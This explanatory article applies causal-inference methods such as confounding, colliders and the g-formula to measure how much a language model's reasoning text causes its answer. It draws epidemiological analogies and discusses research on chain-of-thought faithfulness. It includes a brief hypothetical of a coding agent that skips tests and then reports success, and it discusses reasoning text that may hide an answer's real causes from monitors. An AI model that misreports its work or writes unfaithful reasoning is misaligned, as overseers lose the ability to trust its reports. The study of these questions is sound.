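# Measuring how much a language model's own reasoning text causes its answer

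## How a model's earlier text becomes a cause of its answer

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes between a user's question and its final answer. The model generates this text one small piece at a time, each based on all the text so far, so an early sentence can shape every later sentence as well as the answer. Researchers want to know how much a given sentence contributes. This is a problem in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with how an outcome would change if one of its possible causes changed. It is difficult because nearly every sentence is an effect of the sentences before it and a cause of the ones after it. Epidemiologists face the same structure when a doctor adjusts a drug each month in response to a patient's condition, which in turn responds to the drug.

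### From one token to a whole trace

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A token is a word or a fragment of one. To generate text, the software around the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and feeds the longer text back into the model. This repeats until the token drawn is one that marks the end. Models that work this way are called autoregressive. Some systems always take the most probable token instead of drawing at random, which in principle gives the same output for the same prompt every time.

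The text already present at any point is the prefix. If x is the prompt and z1, z2, z3 and so on are the tokens of the output, the probability of the whole output is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(z | x) = P(z1 | x) × P(z2 | x, z1) × P(z3 | x, z1, z2) × …

*CausalFlip* (2026), a benchmark paper on causal judgment in language models, splits this output into reasoning tokens followed by answer tokens. This split is for the reader's convenience, because the same loop generates both and the answer is the last part of the text.

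Most of what follows uses a small example from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A user asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical reply has six steps: the perimeter is the sum of the sides; the hypotenuse is missing; Pythagoras's theorem applies; c² = 25 + 144 = 169; c = 13 cm; 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm. The reply then gives the answer, 30 cm. Here, a step is a unit of reasoning, usually a sentence, whose effect someone wants to measure, and a trace is one complete run from prompt through reasoning to answer.

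The product rule works just as well with steps as with tokens. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) factors a run into each step given the steps before it, then the answer given all of them. To get the overall probability of an answer y, one sums over every chain of reasoning the model might have written:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, s1, …, sT) × P(s1 | x) × P(s2 | x, s1) × … × P(sT | x, s1, …, sT−1)

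A single trace is one sample from that enormous collection. On another run of the triangle prompt, the model may name the theorem later, skip it, or get the square root wrong.

For an ordinary model with fixed weights, the probabilities for the next token depend only on the prefix. The model's internal computations at earlier positions also depend only on that text, so its next prediction is the same whether it sampled a sentence itself or an experimenter typed the sentence in.

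### The causal graph of a trace

A causal graph is a set of items joined by arrows that run from cause to effect. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* describes such a graph as a picture of the data-generating process, which is the process that gave each variable its value. For a trace, the items are the prompt X, the steps S1 to ST, and the answer Y, in that order. Each item has an arrow to every later item, so the triangle trace, with eight items, has 28 arrows.

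No arrow points from a later step to an earlier one. Step 5 cannot influence step 4, because the model writes step 4 first. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, call this structure the full autoregressive graph and note that it cannot contain cycles. "Feedback", a term that recurs throughout the subject, means that the model's output at one moment is part of its input at the next, so influence still passes forward through time, even though the word may suggest a loop.

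An epidemiologist usually has to argue for a causal graph, and colleagues may dispute it. Here the arrows follow from how the software works. The graph does leave their strength open, and many of the 28 may carry next to nothing. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, express the same structure as a set of equations, one per step:

St = Ft(X, S1, …, St−1, U)

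Each step is some function of the prompt, the earlier steps and U, which stands for influences from outside the system. In a language model, U is mainly the randomness in sampling. Wei and colleagues also separate three levels of causal questions about a trace, and a step may matter a great deal at one level and very little at another. The first level concerns the model's internals, such as how its representation of one thought affects its representation of a later one. The second concerns the distribution of reasoning the model would write if it sampled again. The third concerns one specific trace, exactly as written.

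Some work, such as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), uses a coarser causal graph that treats the whole chain of thought as one variable, c. The model samples c given the prompt, then samples the answer given both the prompt and c. The graph therefore has arrows from the prompt to the reasoning, from the reasoning to the answer, and from the prompt directly to the answer. It suits questions about the prompt, such as whether a hint placed there affects the answer through the reasoning or directly, but it doesn't distinguish between individual reasoning steps.

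### Confounders, mediators, colliders

Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026) define a cause in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* as something that changes an outcome when perturbed. They admit that philosophers would want a fuller definition, but this one is enough to work with, and the terms below all build on it.

A mediator lies on the path between a cause and an outcome. In the triangle trace, the line c² = 169 leads the model to write c = 13, which leads it to answer 30 cm. The line c = 13 therefore mediates the influence of c² = 169 on the answer.

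A confounder is a common cause of the thing under study and the outcome. A researcher might collect thousands of traces on the triangle problem and ask whether the sentence "let me check that" makes a correct answer more likely. In some traces, the model has already written, incorrectly, that the hypotenuse is 16 cm. That error makes both a checking sentence and a wrong answer more likely, so traces with a check could have worse answers on average even if every check helped. The same problem occurs outside reasoning text. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends harder queries to a larger model, so the larger model looks worse in the logs if query difficulty is ignored.

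A collider is a common effect of two other variables, and selecting on it can make them look linked when neither affects the other. For example, a model computing 5² + 12² gets the wrong sum if it squares either number wrongly. These two errors might be unrelated across all traces. But among traces with a wrong sum, a correct 5² is strong evidence of an incorrect 12², so the two steps appear linked. The final answer is itself a collider, since every step points to it, so studying only the traces that ended correctly also selects on a collider.

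### Interventions and potential outcomes

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside, overriding whatever would normally have produced it. The standard notation is do(). Compare these two quantities for step 5 of the triangle trace:

P(Y = 30 cm | S5 = "c = 16 cm") and P(Y = 30 cm | do(S5 = "c = 16 cm"))

The left-hand quantity describes traces in which the model itself wrote the wrong length, and those traces probably contain earlier errors too. The right-hand quantity describes traces that an experimenter takes without selecting them, replacing step 5 with the wrong length and letting the model continue. On the graph, this intervention cuts every arrow into S5 and keeps the arrows out of it. Once the comparison fixes the entire prefix, the two quantities are equal, because the model responds to the text and has no record of who wrote it.

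A potential outcome is the outcome that would follow if a variable took a particular value. Here, Y(13) is the answer the run would reach with "c = 13 cm" at step 5, and Y(16) is the answer it would reach with "c = 16 cm". Frauen and colleagues use the same notation for developers' choices, and define the effect of choosing a over a′ as the average difference E[Y(a) − Y(a′)]. In medicine, as Bashir and colleagues stress, researchers can observe only one potential outcome per person, because nobody can both take a drug and not take it. With a language model, an experimenter can return to the same prefix and sample as many continuations (fresh text from that point on) as the budget allows, so averages are easy to estimate. It is harder to determine what one particular run would have done, because the random draws in U are specific to that run.

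### One sentence in two roles

Consider four moments in a less careful trace on the triangle:

- A: the model decides to estimate the hypotenuse instead of calculating it.
- L: it writes that the hypotenuse is 16 cm.
- C: it writes "let me check that".
- Y: it gives its answer.

The sentence L is a mediator when we measure how much the decision to estimate (A) damaged the answer, because that decision affected the answer through the bad length. When we measure how much the check (C) helped, the same sentence is a confounder, because the bad length prompted the check and can also make the answer wrong.

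Epidemiologists call this pattern treatment-confounder feedback. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* explains that in systems that vary over time, an earlier outcome may be both a mediator for the next outcome and a confounder of the next exposure. In an example from *Enhancing causal inference in population-based neuroimaging data in children and adolescents*, past drinking may affect a teenager's cannabis use, which may in turn affect both later drinking and the brain. In a chain of thought, any step with text before and after it can be both a mediator and a confounder. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains why ordinary regression handles such variables badly. Holding one fixed blocks part of the earlier cause's effect and can open a false path through a collider.

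### What "how much did this step matter" can mean

At least three quantities could answer the question.

The total effect of a step is the change in the answer when an experimenter changes the step and the model regenerates everything after it. The direct effect is the change in the answer when the experimenter changes the step but leaves all later reasoning text unchanged. The mediated effect is the influence that reaches the answer by changing the text in between.

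In symbols, let h be the prefix, s the original step, s′ its replacement and r the original reasoning after it, and let Y equal 1 for the answer 30 cm and 0 for anything else. Then:

Total effect = E[Y | h, do(s′)] − E[Y | h, do(s)]

Direct effect = E[Y | h, s′, r] − E[Y | h, s, r]

Suppose s is "c = 13 cm" and s′ is "c = 16 cm". If the model accepts the wrong length and adds up the sides, it answers 33 cm, and the total effect is large. Restoring the original last step makes the text end with 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 again. The model may well copy the 30, in which case the direct effect is close to zero. The two results are consistent because step 5 affects the answer by determining what step 6 says.

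The two kinds of influence can also cancel. Suppose someone inserts the remark "the answer is probably 33 cm". The remark might directly shift the answer towards 33, but also lead the model to write out a careful check, which shifts it back to 30. The total effect would then be zero, even though both influences are real.

So "how much did this step matter" has no answer until the person asking chooses one of these effects and says what to compare the step with. Replacing "c = 13 cm" with a wrong number, paraphrasing it and deleting it are three different experiments, and there is no reason to expect the same result from each.

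### Causing the answer and explaining it

Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. It is easy to confuse with causal contribution, but reasoning can be high in either one and low in the other.

A reasoning step can change the answer without describing the computation behind it, so even a step the model needs can mislead someone who reads it as an explanation. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) raise the possibility that extra tokens help only because they give the model more computation before it must answer. In that case, removing the text would make the model perform worse, even though a reader could learn nothing from the text about how the model reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports a related view from Levy and colleagues, that a chain of thought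 may be better regarded as "externalized computational state" than as communication.

An answer can also depend on something that appears nowhere in the reasoning, which the arrow from X to Y allows for. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats that arrow as a shortcut and requires that, in faithful reasoning, the prompt's influence pass through the text. Lanham and colleagues call reasoning text post-hoc if the model produces it once the conclusion is already guaranteed. Such text may be logically flawless, a point that *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes by defining two tests. A consistency test compares the model's steps with the correct ones, and a model can pass it even if it worked out the answer first and filled in the steps afterwards. An intervention test changes a step so that it contradicts the prompt, then checks whether the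 answer follows the changed step.

Liu and colleagues describe the contrast using two graphs of the same trace. One shows which earlier steps a reader would need to derive a given step. For example, deriving c = 13 requires only c² = 169. The other shows how much the model's prediction of that step actually depends on each piece of earlier text. They call a chain of thought faithful to the extent that the two graphs agree.

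Researchers disagree about how much a model's reasoning text must contribute causally to its answer to count as faithful. Barez and colleagues require that the steps be causally relevant, that the conclusion depend on them, and that the text disclose all the critical causes. They also include soundness, meaning correct reasoning, though they concede that a model may reason badly and report it faithfully. Zaman and Srivastava object to a common inference from this kind of standard, that an incomplete account is a false one. They argue that any account in words of a computation spread across a large network has to leave things out, and that it can do so without being false. Easy questions raise another problem for the definition. A model that could answer straight from the prompt may still write out an accurate derivation, and altering a line of it may not change the answer. It seems odd to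 call that derivation unfaithful only because the model did not need it.

Experiments on a model's reasoning text can determine whether the text causes the answer. Determining whether the text also accurately describes what the model computed would require an independent account of that computation, which no one has for most reasoning.

The distinction matters most to people who monitor models by reading their reasoning to catch deception, bad motives or dangerous plans before the models act on them. Barez and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign. The car generates text stating that there are no obstacles ahead, and engineers who trust the text debug the wrong fault. Such trust is common. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and they estimate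 that 217 base a central claim on the assumption that the text reflects the model's internal computation. About 31 of those papers do so for safety purposes such as human oversight.

A monitor can use a model's reasoning text to predict what the model will do, or edit the text to try to change what it does. Suppose a coding agent writes that the tests are slow and it will skip them, and then reports success. If the agent would have skipped the tests whatever it wrote, the sentence is still excellent evidence of what it was about to do, but deleting it wouldn't have stopped the agent. If the sentence influenced the decision, rewriting it might have changed the outcome. The wording is the same in both cases, so a monitor who wants to intervene has to find out which one applies.

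## Why comparing finished traces misleads

The easiest way to estimate what a step contributes is to compare how often finished traces with and without it reach the right answer, which requires only the recorded text. This estimate is wrong when there is treatment-confounder feedback. The usual fix is to compare only traces that match on possible confounders, but that can also give a wrong estimate. Epidemiologists encountered both errors in studies of drugs that patients take for years.

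### Two wrong answers from a million patients

*An Introduction to G Methods*, by Naimi, Cole and Kennedy, describes an invented study of one million people with HIV. Each person either takes or skips a treatment at the start. A clinic later measures their viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, and classes it as high or low. Each person then takes or skips a second treatment, and the study ends with a count of their CD4 cells, which are immune cells that HIV destroys. A higher count generally means better health. Because the data are invented, the true effects are known. Each treatment adds 25 cells per cubic millimetre, so taking both instead of neither adds 50.

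The crude contrast compares people who took both treatments with people who took neither. Their average counts are 155.5 and 94.6, a difference of 60.9, which is too high. Adjusting for viral load in a regression lowers the estimate to 42.6, which is too low.

The whole discrepancy arises because the groups differ in how many people have a high viral load at the second visit. In this cohort, people with a high load end up with about 32.5 more CD4 cells than people with a low load who took the same treatments. Early treatment also raises the share of people with a high load by 22 percentage points, from 39% to 61%. A doctor would expect the reverse in both cases, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic. Among people with the same viral load, those who took both treatments have about 43 more cells than those who took neither. Early treatment adds about 7 more by changing the viral load (22%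 of 32.5), so the right answer is 50.

The crude contrast starts from the same 43 but adds far too much. People with a high load took the second treatment 69% of the time, and people with a low load 31% of the time, so 78% of the people who took both treatments had a high load, against 22% of those who took neither. This gap in high load is 55 points instead of 22, and most of it is confounding, because it reflects who received the second treatment. The adjusted contrast adds too little, because it compares people with equal viral loads, which sets the gap to zero and leaves out the 7 cells.

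For the second treatment alone, a regression that includes viral load gives 25.0, the true value, because viral load comes before that treatment and cannot be one of its effects. Ordinary adjustment becomes a problem when a researcher wants the joint effect of an early and a late treatment, because viral load is an effect of the first and a cause of the second.

*Time-varying confounding* notes that James Robins proposed a solution in 1986, in work on deaths among people exposed to a hazard over a long period. His g-methods are the g-formula, which simulates the cohort under each treatment plan; inverse probability weighting, which weights some recorded patients more than others; and g-estimation, which works backwards from the last treatment to the first. All three return 50.0 on the invented cohort.

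In real data, the errors can reverse a conclusion. *Marginal structural models to estimate the causal effect of zidovudine* (2000) used records of HIV-positive men to estimate how an early HIV drug affected survival. Before any adjustment, men on the drug died at 3.6 times the rate of men not on it. Adjusting for the men's condition at the start of the study reduced the ratio to 2.3. Weighting, which also accounted for changes in CD4 count during the study, gave a ratio of 0.7 (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 1.0), so the drug had probably lowered the death rate.

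### What adjustment can add

A variable in the middle may also be a collider, and then adjusting for it causes a second error, separate from blocking a path.

Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, show this error in a second invented study, of 32,000 people, in which neither of two HIV treatments affects the final health score. A coin flip decides who gets the first treatment. The chance of getting the second is 0.8 for people whose CD4 count is low by then and 0.4 for everyone else. People treated twice average 54.7 on the final score and people never treated average 68, a crude difference of −13.3. The difference is −8 among people with a low CD4 count at the midpoint and also −8 among those with a high count, so any weighted average of the two groups gives −8, although the true effect is zero.

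In this study, the midpoint count has no influence on the final score, so there is no path to block. But the count is affected by both the first treatment and how badly the virus had already damaged the person's immune system, which nobody recorded. Someone with a low count despite treatment probably has worse damage than someone with a low count and no treatment. So among people with low counts, those who were treated tend to be sicker, which makes treatment appear harmful. Regression and matching have the same fault as sorting people into groups, since they also compare people with equal midpoint counts.

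### The same trap in a chain of thought

The following invented example has the same structure and will serve for the rest of the subject. A model answers one fixed maths problem many times, and each trace has four moments:

- A: the model writes a good plan, with probability 0.5.
- L: it writes an intermediate expression, which is clean with probability 0.8 if there was a plan and 0.4 if there wasn't. Otherwise the expression is messy.
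- C: it writes a self-check, with probability 0.2 after a clean expression and 0.8 after a messy one.
- Y: it answers. The chance of a correct answer is 0.2 + 0.5L + 0.2C, where L is 1 for a clean expression and C is 1 if there is a check.

The letters match those of the triangle trace, although A was a bad decision there and is a good one here. In 10,000 traces, the expected counts are:

| Plan | Expression | Self-check | Traces | Correct |
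|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Clean | Yes | 800 | 720 |
| Yes | Clean | No | 3,200 | 2,240 |
| Yes | Messy | Yes | 800 | 320 |
| Yes | Messy | No | 200 | 40 |
| No | Clean | Yes | 400 | 360 |
| No | Clean | No | 1,600 | 1,120 |
| No | Messy | Yes | 2,400 | 960 |
| No | Messy | No | 600 | 120 |

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much a plan and a check together improve the answer, compared with neither. If an experimenter put both into every trace, 80% of the expressions would be clean and every trace would have a check:

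0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.80

If the experimenter kept both out of every trace, 40% of the expressions would be clean:

0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.40

The true effect is therefore 0.40. Half comes from the check and half from the plan, which works only by making a clean expression more likely.

Of the 1,600 finished traces with both a plan and a check, 1,040 are correct, a rate of 0.650. Of the 2,200 with neither, 1,240 are correct, a rate of 0.564. The unadjusted difference is 0.086, about a fifth of the true effect.

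As with the HIV cohort, the middle variable explains the result. A plan raises the share of clean expressions by 40 points. But the model mostly checks itself when the expression is messy, so selecting traces with a check also selects for traces where the plan didn't work. Only 50% of the traces with a plan and a check have a clean expression, against 73% of the traces with neither, so the plan appears to lower the share by 23 points.

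Adjusting for L means comparing traces with equally good expressions. When the expression is clean, the success rate is 0.9 with a plan and a check and 0.7 with neither. When it is messy, the rates are 0.4 and 0.2. The adjusted contrast is 0.20 in both cases, which is half the true joint effect of the plan and the check. It is the effect of the check alone, and someone who read it as the joint effect would wrongly conclude that planning is useless. The plan has no direct effect on the answer once the expression and the check are fixed, but the joint effect also includes the plan's effect through the expression.

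This example has no hidden common cause of the expression and the answer, so adjustment blocks a path without opening a collider. Suppose instead that half the traces come from easy problems and half from hard ones. On the easy problems, the expression is clean 95% of the time with a plan and 60% without. On the hard ones, the figures are 65% and 20%, so the averages are still 80% and 40%. Suppose also that an easy problem adds 0.1 to the chance of a correct answer and a hard one subtracts 0.1. The true joint effect is still 0.40, but the adjusted contrast falls to 0.17 among clean expressions and 0.16 among messy ones. A clean expression without a plan probably came from an easy problem, and a messy one with a plan probably came from a hard problem. Among traces with the same quality of expression, those with plans therefore include a larger share of hard problems.

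On a single prompt, the prefix contains everything the model responds to, so holding its full text fixed rules out hidden causes of this kind. But almost no two traces share the same full text, so anyone comparing finished traces has to reduce them to a few labels, such as "clean" or "contains a check". Whatever the labels leave out can then act as a hidden cause, and so can differences between prompts when a study pools them.

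### Self-checks that look harmful

In every row of the example, the check adds 0.2 to the chance of a correct answer. Yet 2,360 of the 4,400 traces with a check are correct (0.536), compared with 3,520 of the 5,600 without one (0.629). Comparing these rates makes the check look harmful because messy expressions prompt most of the checks. The same error could occur with "let me check that" in the triangle trace.

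Studies of real traces have found the same pattern. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, 2025) measured the share of each trace that ten reasoning models spent on review, meaning checking, restating or backtracking over earlier work. Hard questions might both provoke review and lower accuracy, so they sampled 16 traces per question and compared each trace only with others on the same question. More review still went with lower accuracy for most of the models, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite on maths.

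Comparing traces within a question removes differences in difficulty between questions, but not differences in what went wrong earlier in each trace. Every trace in the invented example answers the same problem, and the example shows that earlier errors alone can make a useful check look harmful. Feng and colleagues similarly proposed that review is a stand-in for failed lines of reasoning, and found that the share of steps in abandoned branches predicted accuracy better than review did.

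They then ran two tests that they describe as causal, one much stronger than the other. In the weaker test, they sampled 64 traces per problem and picked the one with the smallest share of failed steps. This beat a random pick by roughly 5 to 13 points on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems. But choosing among finished traces doesn't change them, so selecting on a feature that merely predicts success would also raise accuracy. In the invented example, choosing only traces without a self-check would raise accuracy from 0.588 to 0.629, even though deleting the check from any trace that has one would make a correct answer less likely.

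In a stronger test, Feng and colleagues edited traces that had ended in wrong answers, cutting out an abandoned branch and letting the model continue from there. When they removed the last such branch, DeepSeek R1's chance of a correct answer rose from 9.7% to 23.8%, and GPT-OSS 120B's rose from 16.5% to 27.3%. This is good evidence that a failed attempt can harm the reasoning that follows it. The result probably overstates the harm from a typical failed attempt, because an abandoned branch is most likely to have misled the model in traces that ended in wrong answers.

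A second study uses another way to separate a step's appearance from its effect. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) searched more than a million traces for "Aha!" moments, in which a model drops its approach midway and tries another. These shifts appeared in about 6.3% of traces and usually went with lower accuracy. But accuracy on a standard maths test rose by 8.41 points when the researchers prompted the model to reconsider answers it had been especially uncertain about.

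d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that spontaneous shifts are symptoms of unstable reasoning. They may well be, but a symptom can also be part of the cure, and the lower accuracy can't tell us whether a given shift helped. Their formal definition of an "Aha!" moment has the same weakness, since it requires traces with a shift to be correct more often than all traces on that problem. The self-check in the invented example would fail this requirement, at 0.536 against 0.588. The prompted reconsideration isn't a perfect comparison either. It gave the model a second pass after a complete first answer, so it tested a different event from a change of mind halfway through, and some of the gain may have come simply from having another attempt.

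Averaging the effects of steps by type can also mislead, because steps with nearly the same wording can have very different effects. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* compares two self-checks in one model's answer to a geometry problem, both beginning with "Alternatively, maybe" and both suggesting there was an error. Continuations were sampled before and after each check to measure how it changed the chance of the model's final answer. The first check left that chance unchanged, while the second, which uncovered a sign error in the position of a point, raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

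The labels also contain mistakes. Feng and colleagues used a language model to decide which passages were review, and it agreed with human labels 90% of the time. Even random mislabelling doesn't always pull estimates towards zero. Hernán and Robins show that when treatments vary over time, adjusting for an earlier treatment that was recorded with errors doesn't fully remove its influence, so a later treatment with no effect can appear to have one.

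### A sentence that predicts the answer and barely affects it

Confounding can also make a step with almost no effect look decisive. In *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), the model Qwen3-8B read résumés for a mid-level IT job and decided whether to offer an interview. The paper focuses on eight prompts where the decision varied between runs, averaging 46% yes. When a trace contained the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no", the decision was no 99% of the time.

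If a researcher ranked sentences by how well they predict the model's decision about a candidate, "Therefore, the answer is no" would be near the top. But Macar and colleagues found that its causal effect was minuscule. They measured a sentence's effect by comparing the chance of a yes just before it with the chance just after it. By the time the model writes "Therefore, the answer is no", its earlier reasoning has already made a no almost certain, so the sentence can change very little. The sentences that did push the model strongly towards no included ones calling the candidate overqualified.

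In the causal graph, the confounder is all of the preceding text, which produces both the sentence and the decision. Adjusting for it would require traces with the same preceding reasoning in which the model did not announce its conclusion, and a collection of finished traces will contain few if any of those. The sentence's effect is small at the points where the model actually writes it, but the same words might change the decision a good deal if an experimenter inserted them at the start of the reasoning.

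### Keeping only the correct answers

Discarding the traces that ended in a wrong answer changes the mix of traces, because the answer is a collider. Researchers sometimes do this to study how a model reasons when its reasoning works. In the invented example, 60% of all traces have a clean expression, but 76% of the correct ones do. Anything more common in traces with clean expressions will therefore look more common among correct traces than among all traces, even though the model is the same.

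In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) measured how this affects a faithfulness score. They gave models arithmetic problems with linked operations, then posed each problem again with one intermediate value changed. The score is the share of problems on which the model's new answer correctly followed from the change. A program computed the correct answer to every altered problem, so they could score all of them, including those where the model had got the original wrong.

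GLM-5.3 scored 0.507 on 1,000 problems and 0.581, or 7.4 points higher, on the 51.5% whose original version it had answered correctly. Three other models also scored higher on the problems whose original version they had answered correctly, by 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, though the two smaller gaps could easily be chance.

The size of such a gap follows from a short formula:

gap = Cov(follows the change, original correct) / P(original correct)

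Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two things tend to occur together. The gap disappears if following the change is unrelated to getting the original right. It also disappears if the model gets every original right, because then there is nothing to discard.

Difficulty is an obvious possible explanation for the gap. Problems with fewer operations are easier to get right, and GLM-5.3 also followed changes to them more often. Pan and Pan tried to correct for this by reweighting the correct answers so that problems with many operations counted for more. This removed 23% to 34% of the gap, depending on how they calculated the weights, and still left the score at about 0.56.

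The rest of the gap has no established explanation. Pan and Pan describe one possible mechanism, in which a model can get a problem right either by relying on its written reasoning or by taking a shortcut, and the correct answer acts as a collider that links the two. They found no shortcut use in their main runs and do not attribute the gap to it, but their detector could miss a model that silently used a correct cue. A simpler possibility is that the score partly measures skill. Pan and Pan posed each altered problem as a separate task, so a model had to do the arithmetic correctly to score on it. Whatever made the original problem manageable probably helped with the altered version too.

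Among the 18 papers that Pan and Pan reviewed, one looked for shortcuts only in correct solutions to Putnam competition problems, and another measured the importance of reasoning steps only in correct answers to a multiple-choice test. Pan and Pan recommend scoring every trace, right or wrong, wherever possible. They could do this themselves because a program could calculate the correct answer to each altered problem. Most questions in ordinary language have no such program, so for those Pan and Pan ask researchers to state which answers they kept.

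## Simulating forward from a fixed step: the g-formula

The g-formula recovers the true joint effect of the plan and the check, 0.40, from the same 10,000 invented traces. The crude comparison gave 0.09 and the adjusted one gave 0.20. The g-formula removes the model's own tendencies to plan and to check from the calculation and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged.

### Deleting two factors

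Naimi and colleagues start their derivation from the same kind of time-ordered product that gives the probability of a whole trace. For the plan A, the expression L, the check C and the answer Y, the product is:

P(a, l, c, y) = P(a) × P(l | a) × P(c | a, l) × P(y | a, l, c)

The factors P(a) and P(c | a, l) describe how often the model plans and how often it checks. An experimenter who puts a plan and a check into every trace overrides both habits, so both factors drop out. The other two factors describe how the model responds to the text in front of it, and the intervention doesn't touch them. Summing over the possible expressions gives the g-formula:

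P(correct if we set a and c) = Σ P(correct | a, l, c) × P(l | a)

In the invented example, the expression is either clean or messy, so the sum has two terms:

- Plan and check: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80
- Neither: 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40

The crude comparison uses the same four success rates but weights each expression by P(l | a, c), its share among traces that contain that plan and that check. Adjusting for L instead uses the same weights for both groups.

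The formula also works on the invented HIV trial in which neither treatment had any effect and adjustment gave −8. Without treatment, 25% of people have a high CD4 count at the midpoint, and with early treatment 50% do. Hernán and Robins weight the average health scores by these proportions and get 60 for people never treated (84 × 0.25 + 52 × 0.75) and 60 for people always treated (76 × 0.50 + 44 × 0.50). The difference is correctly zero, even though nobody recorded the immune damage that biased the adjusted analysis.

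Setting only the plan deletes only P(a), so the model still checks its work whenever it normally would. It then answers correctly 66.4% of the time with a plan and 51.2% without, so the plan raises the probability of a correct answer by 0.15. Fixing the check as well increases this effect to 0.20. The first effect is smaller because the model writes more messy expressions without a plan, which leads it to check more often, and those checks recover part of the lost accuracy.

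Hernán and Robins also allow replacing a deleted factor with a rule. If the rule is to always plan and to check only after a messy expression, the success rate is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64, compared with 0.60 for always planning and never checking.

### Sampling in place of the sum

In a real trace, L is free text. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could write 10^500 continuations of 100 tokens, so nobody can add up the terms one by one. But Hernán and Robins point out that the g-formula can be treated as a simulation, and a language model can run that simulation itself.

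To measure the total effect of "c = 13 cm" in the triangle trace, an experimenter keeps the prompt and the first four steps, adds "c = 13 cm", lets the model write the rest, and records whether the answer is 30 cm. Because the model produces each continuation with the probability that the formula gives it, the share of runs that answer 30 cm is an unbiased Monte Carlo estimate of the sum. The experimenter then repeats the procedure with "c = 16 cm" and subtracts the second estimate from the first.

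*Project Ariadne* (2026), a framework for auditing AI agents, follows this procedure. It replaces one reasoning step with a contradictory one, then reruns the agent from that point, resampling all the later steps.

Setting two steps takes more care than setting one. To set both the plan and the check, the experimenter has to insert the plan, let the model write its expression, stop the model, insert the check, and let it finish. Inserting the plan, an expression and the check together would hold the expression fixed, and the measured effect would fall back to 0.20.

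The simulation also runs only forward. Im, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Deep Autoregressive Models as Causal Inference Engines* that when they fix part of a sequence of actions and sample the rest, the fixed part must come first, because each sampled action depends on the ones before it. Similarly, an experimenter can fix step 5 and sample step 6, but can't fix step 5 and sample the steps 1 to 4 that would have led to it.

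### Nothing to fit

Epidemiologists use the same simulation, but they don't know any of the probabilities. *gfoRmula* (Lin, McGrath and colleagues, 2019) describes software for estimating them and running the simulation. The analyst first fits a statistical model for each variable given the history before it, such as a logistic regression for whether a patient's viral load is high this month. The software then draws at least 10,000 simulated patients from the fitted models under each treatment plan. To get a confidence interval, it repeats both the fitting and the simulation on many resampled versions of the data.

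Naimi and colleagues warn that an error in any one of those fitted models can bias the result. For example, an analyst might assume that a patient's CD4 count depends on average treatment so far when it really depends on last month's dose. The simulated patients would then drift further from real ones each month. As a partial safeguard, the software also simulates the cohort with no intervention, and the analyst can compare that simulation with what happened to the real patients. A good match is reassuring, but the models could still be wrong about treatment plans that few real patients followed.

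Im and colleagues replaced the regressions with one autoregressive model trained on records of mazes, chess endgames and decisions on academic papers. This model can handle much richer histories, but its probabilities are still estimates of how an outside system behaves.

For a chain of thought, the language model is the system under study. Its next-token probabilities are the true ones by definition, because the software samples the trace from them. Sampling continuations therefore doesn't require fitting a model that could be wrong, and the only statistical error comes from using a finite number of continuations.

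### The three assumptions

The g-formula produces a number from any table of data, but that number is a causal effect only under three assumptions, which epidemiologists call consistency, sequential exchangeability and positivity.

**Consistency** means that someone who happened to receive a treatment has the same outcome they would have had if an experimenter had assigned it. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *A Tale of Three Frameworks*, write this as Y = Y(a) if A = a, and give obesity as a classic case where it fails. People can lose weight through exercise, surgery or illness, which affect the heart very differently, so "the effect of obesity" on heart disease has no single value.

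With a language model, consistency holds for an exact string of tokens if the weights and sampling settings stay the same. The inserted text must also go where the model's own reasoning would be. A sentence pasted into the user's message creates a different prefix, and the model may treat it as the user's opinion.

Consistency fails for loose descriptions such as "a self-check". Two checks with the same opening words had very different effects in the geometry problem described earlier, so the effect of a check depends on which checks the experimenter inserts and how often. "No check" is even vaguer, because the model has to write something in its place. An experimenter could redraw the next sentence until it isn't a check, but they would still have to decide whether the model may check its work two sentences later.

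**Sequential exchangeability** means that, among cases with the same recorded history, the next treatment is unrelated to how each case would turn out under any given treatment. In medicine, it requires a record of everything that influences both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome. Hernán and Robins say researchers can never be certain they have such a record, because a study with a hidden confounder can produce the same data as one without.

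For a language model, the assumption follows from how the software works. In an ordinary transformer, the design behind nearly all current models, the tokens and weights determine every internal value, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Anything that both makes the model more likely to write a check and affects its answer must therefore be in the weights, the prefix or the random draws. The weights are the same in every run, the comparison holds the prefix fixed, and each new random draw is independent of the earlier ones, so there is no hidden confounder.

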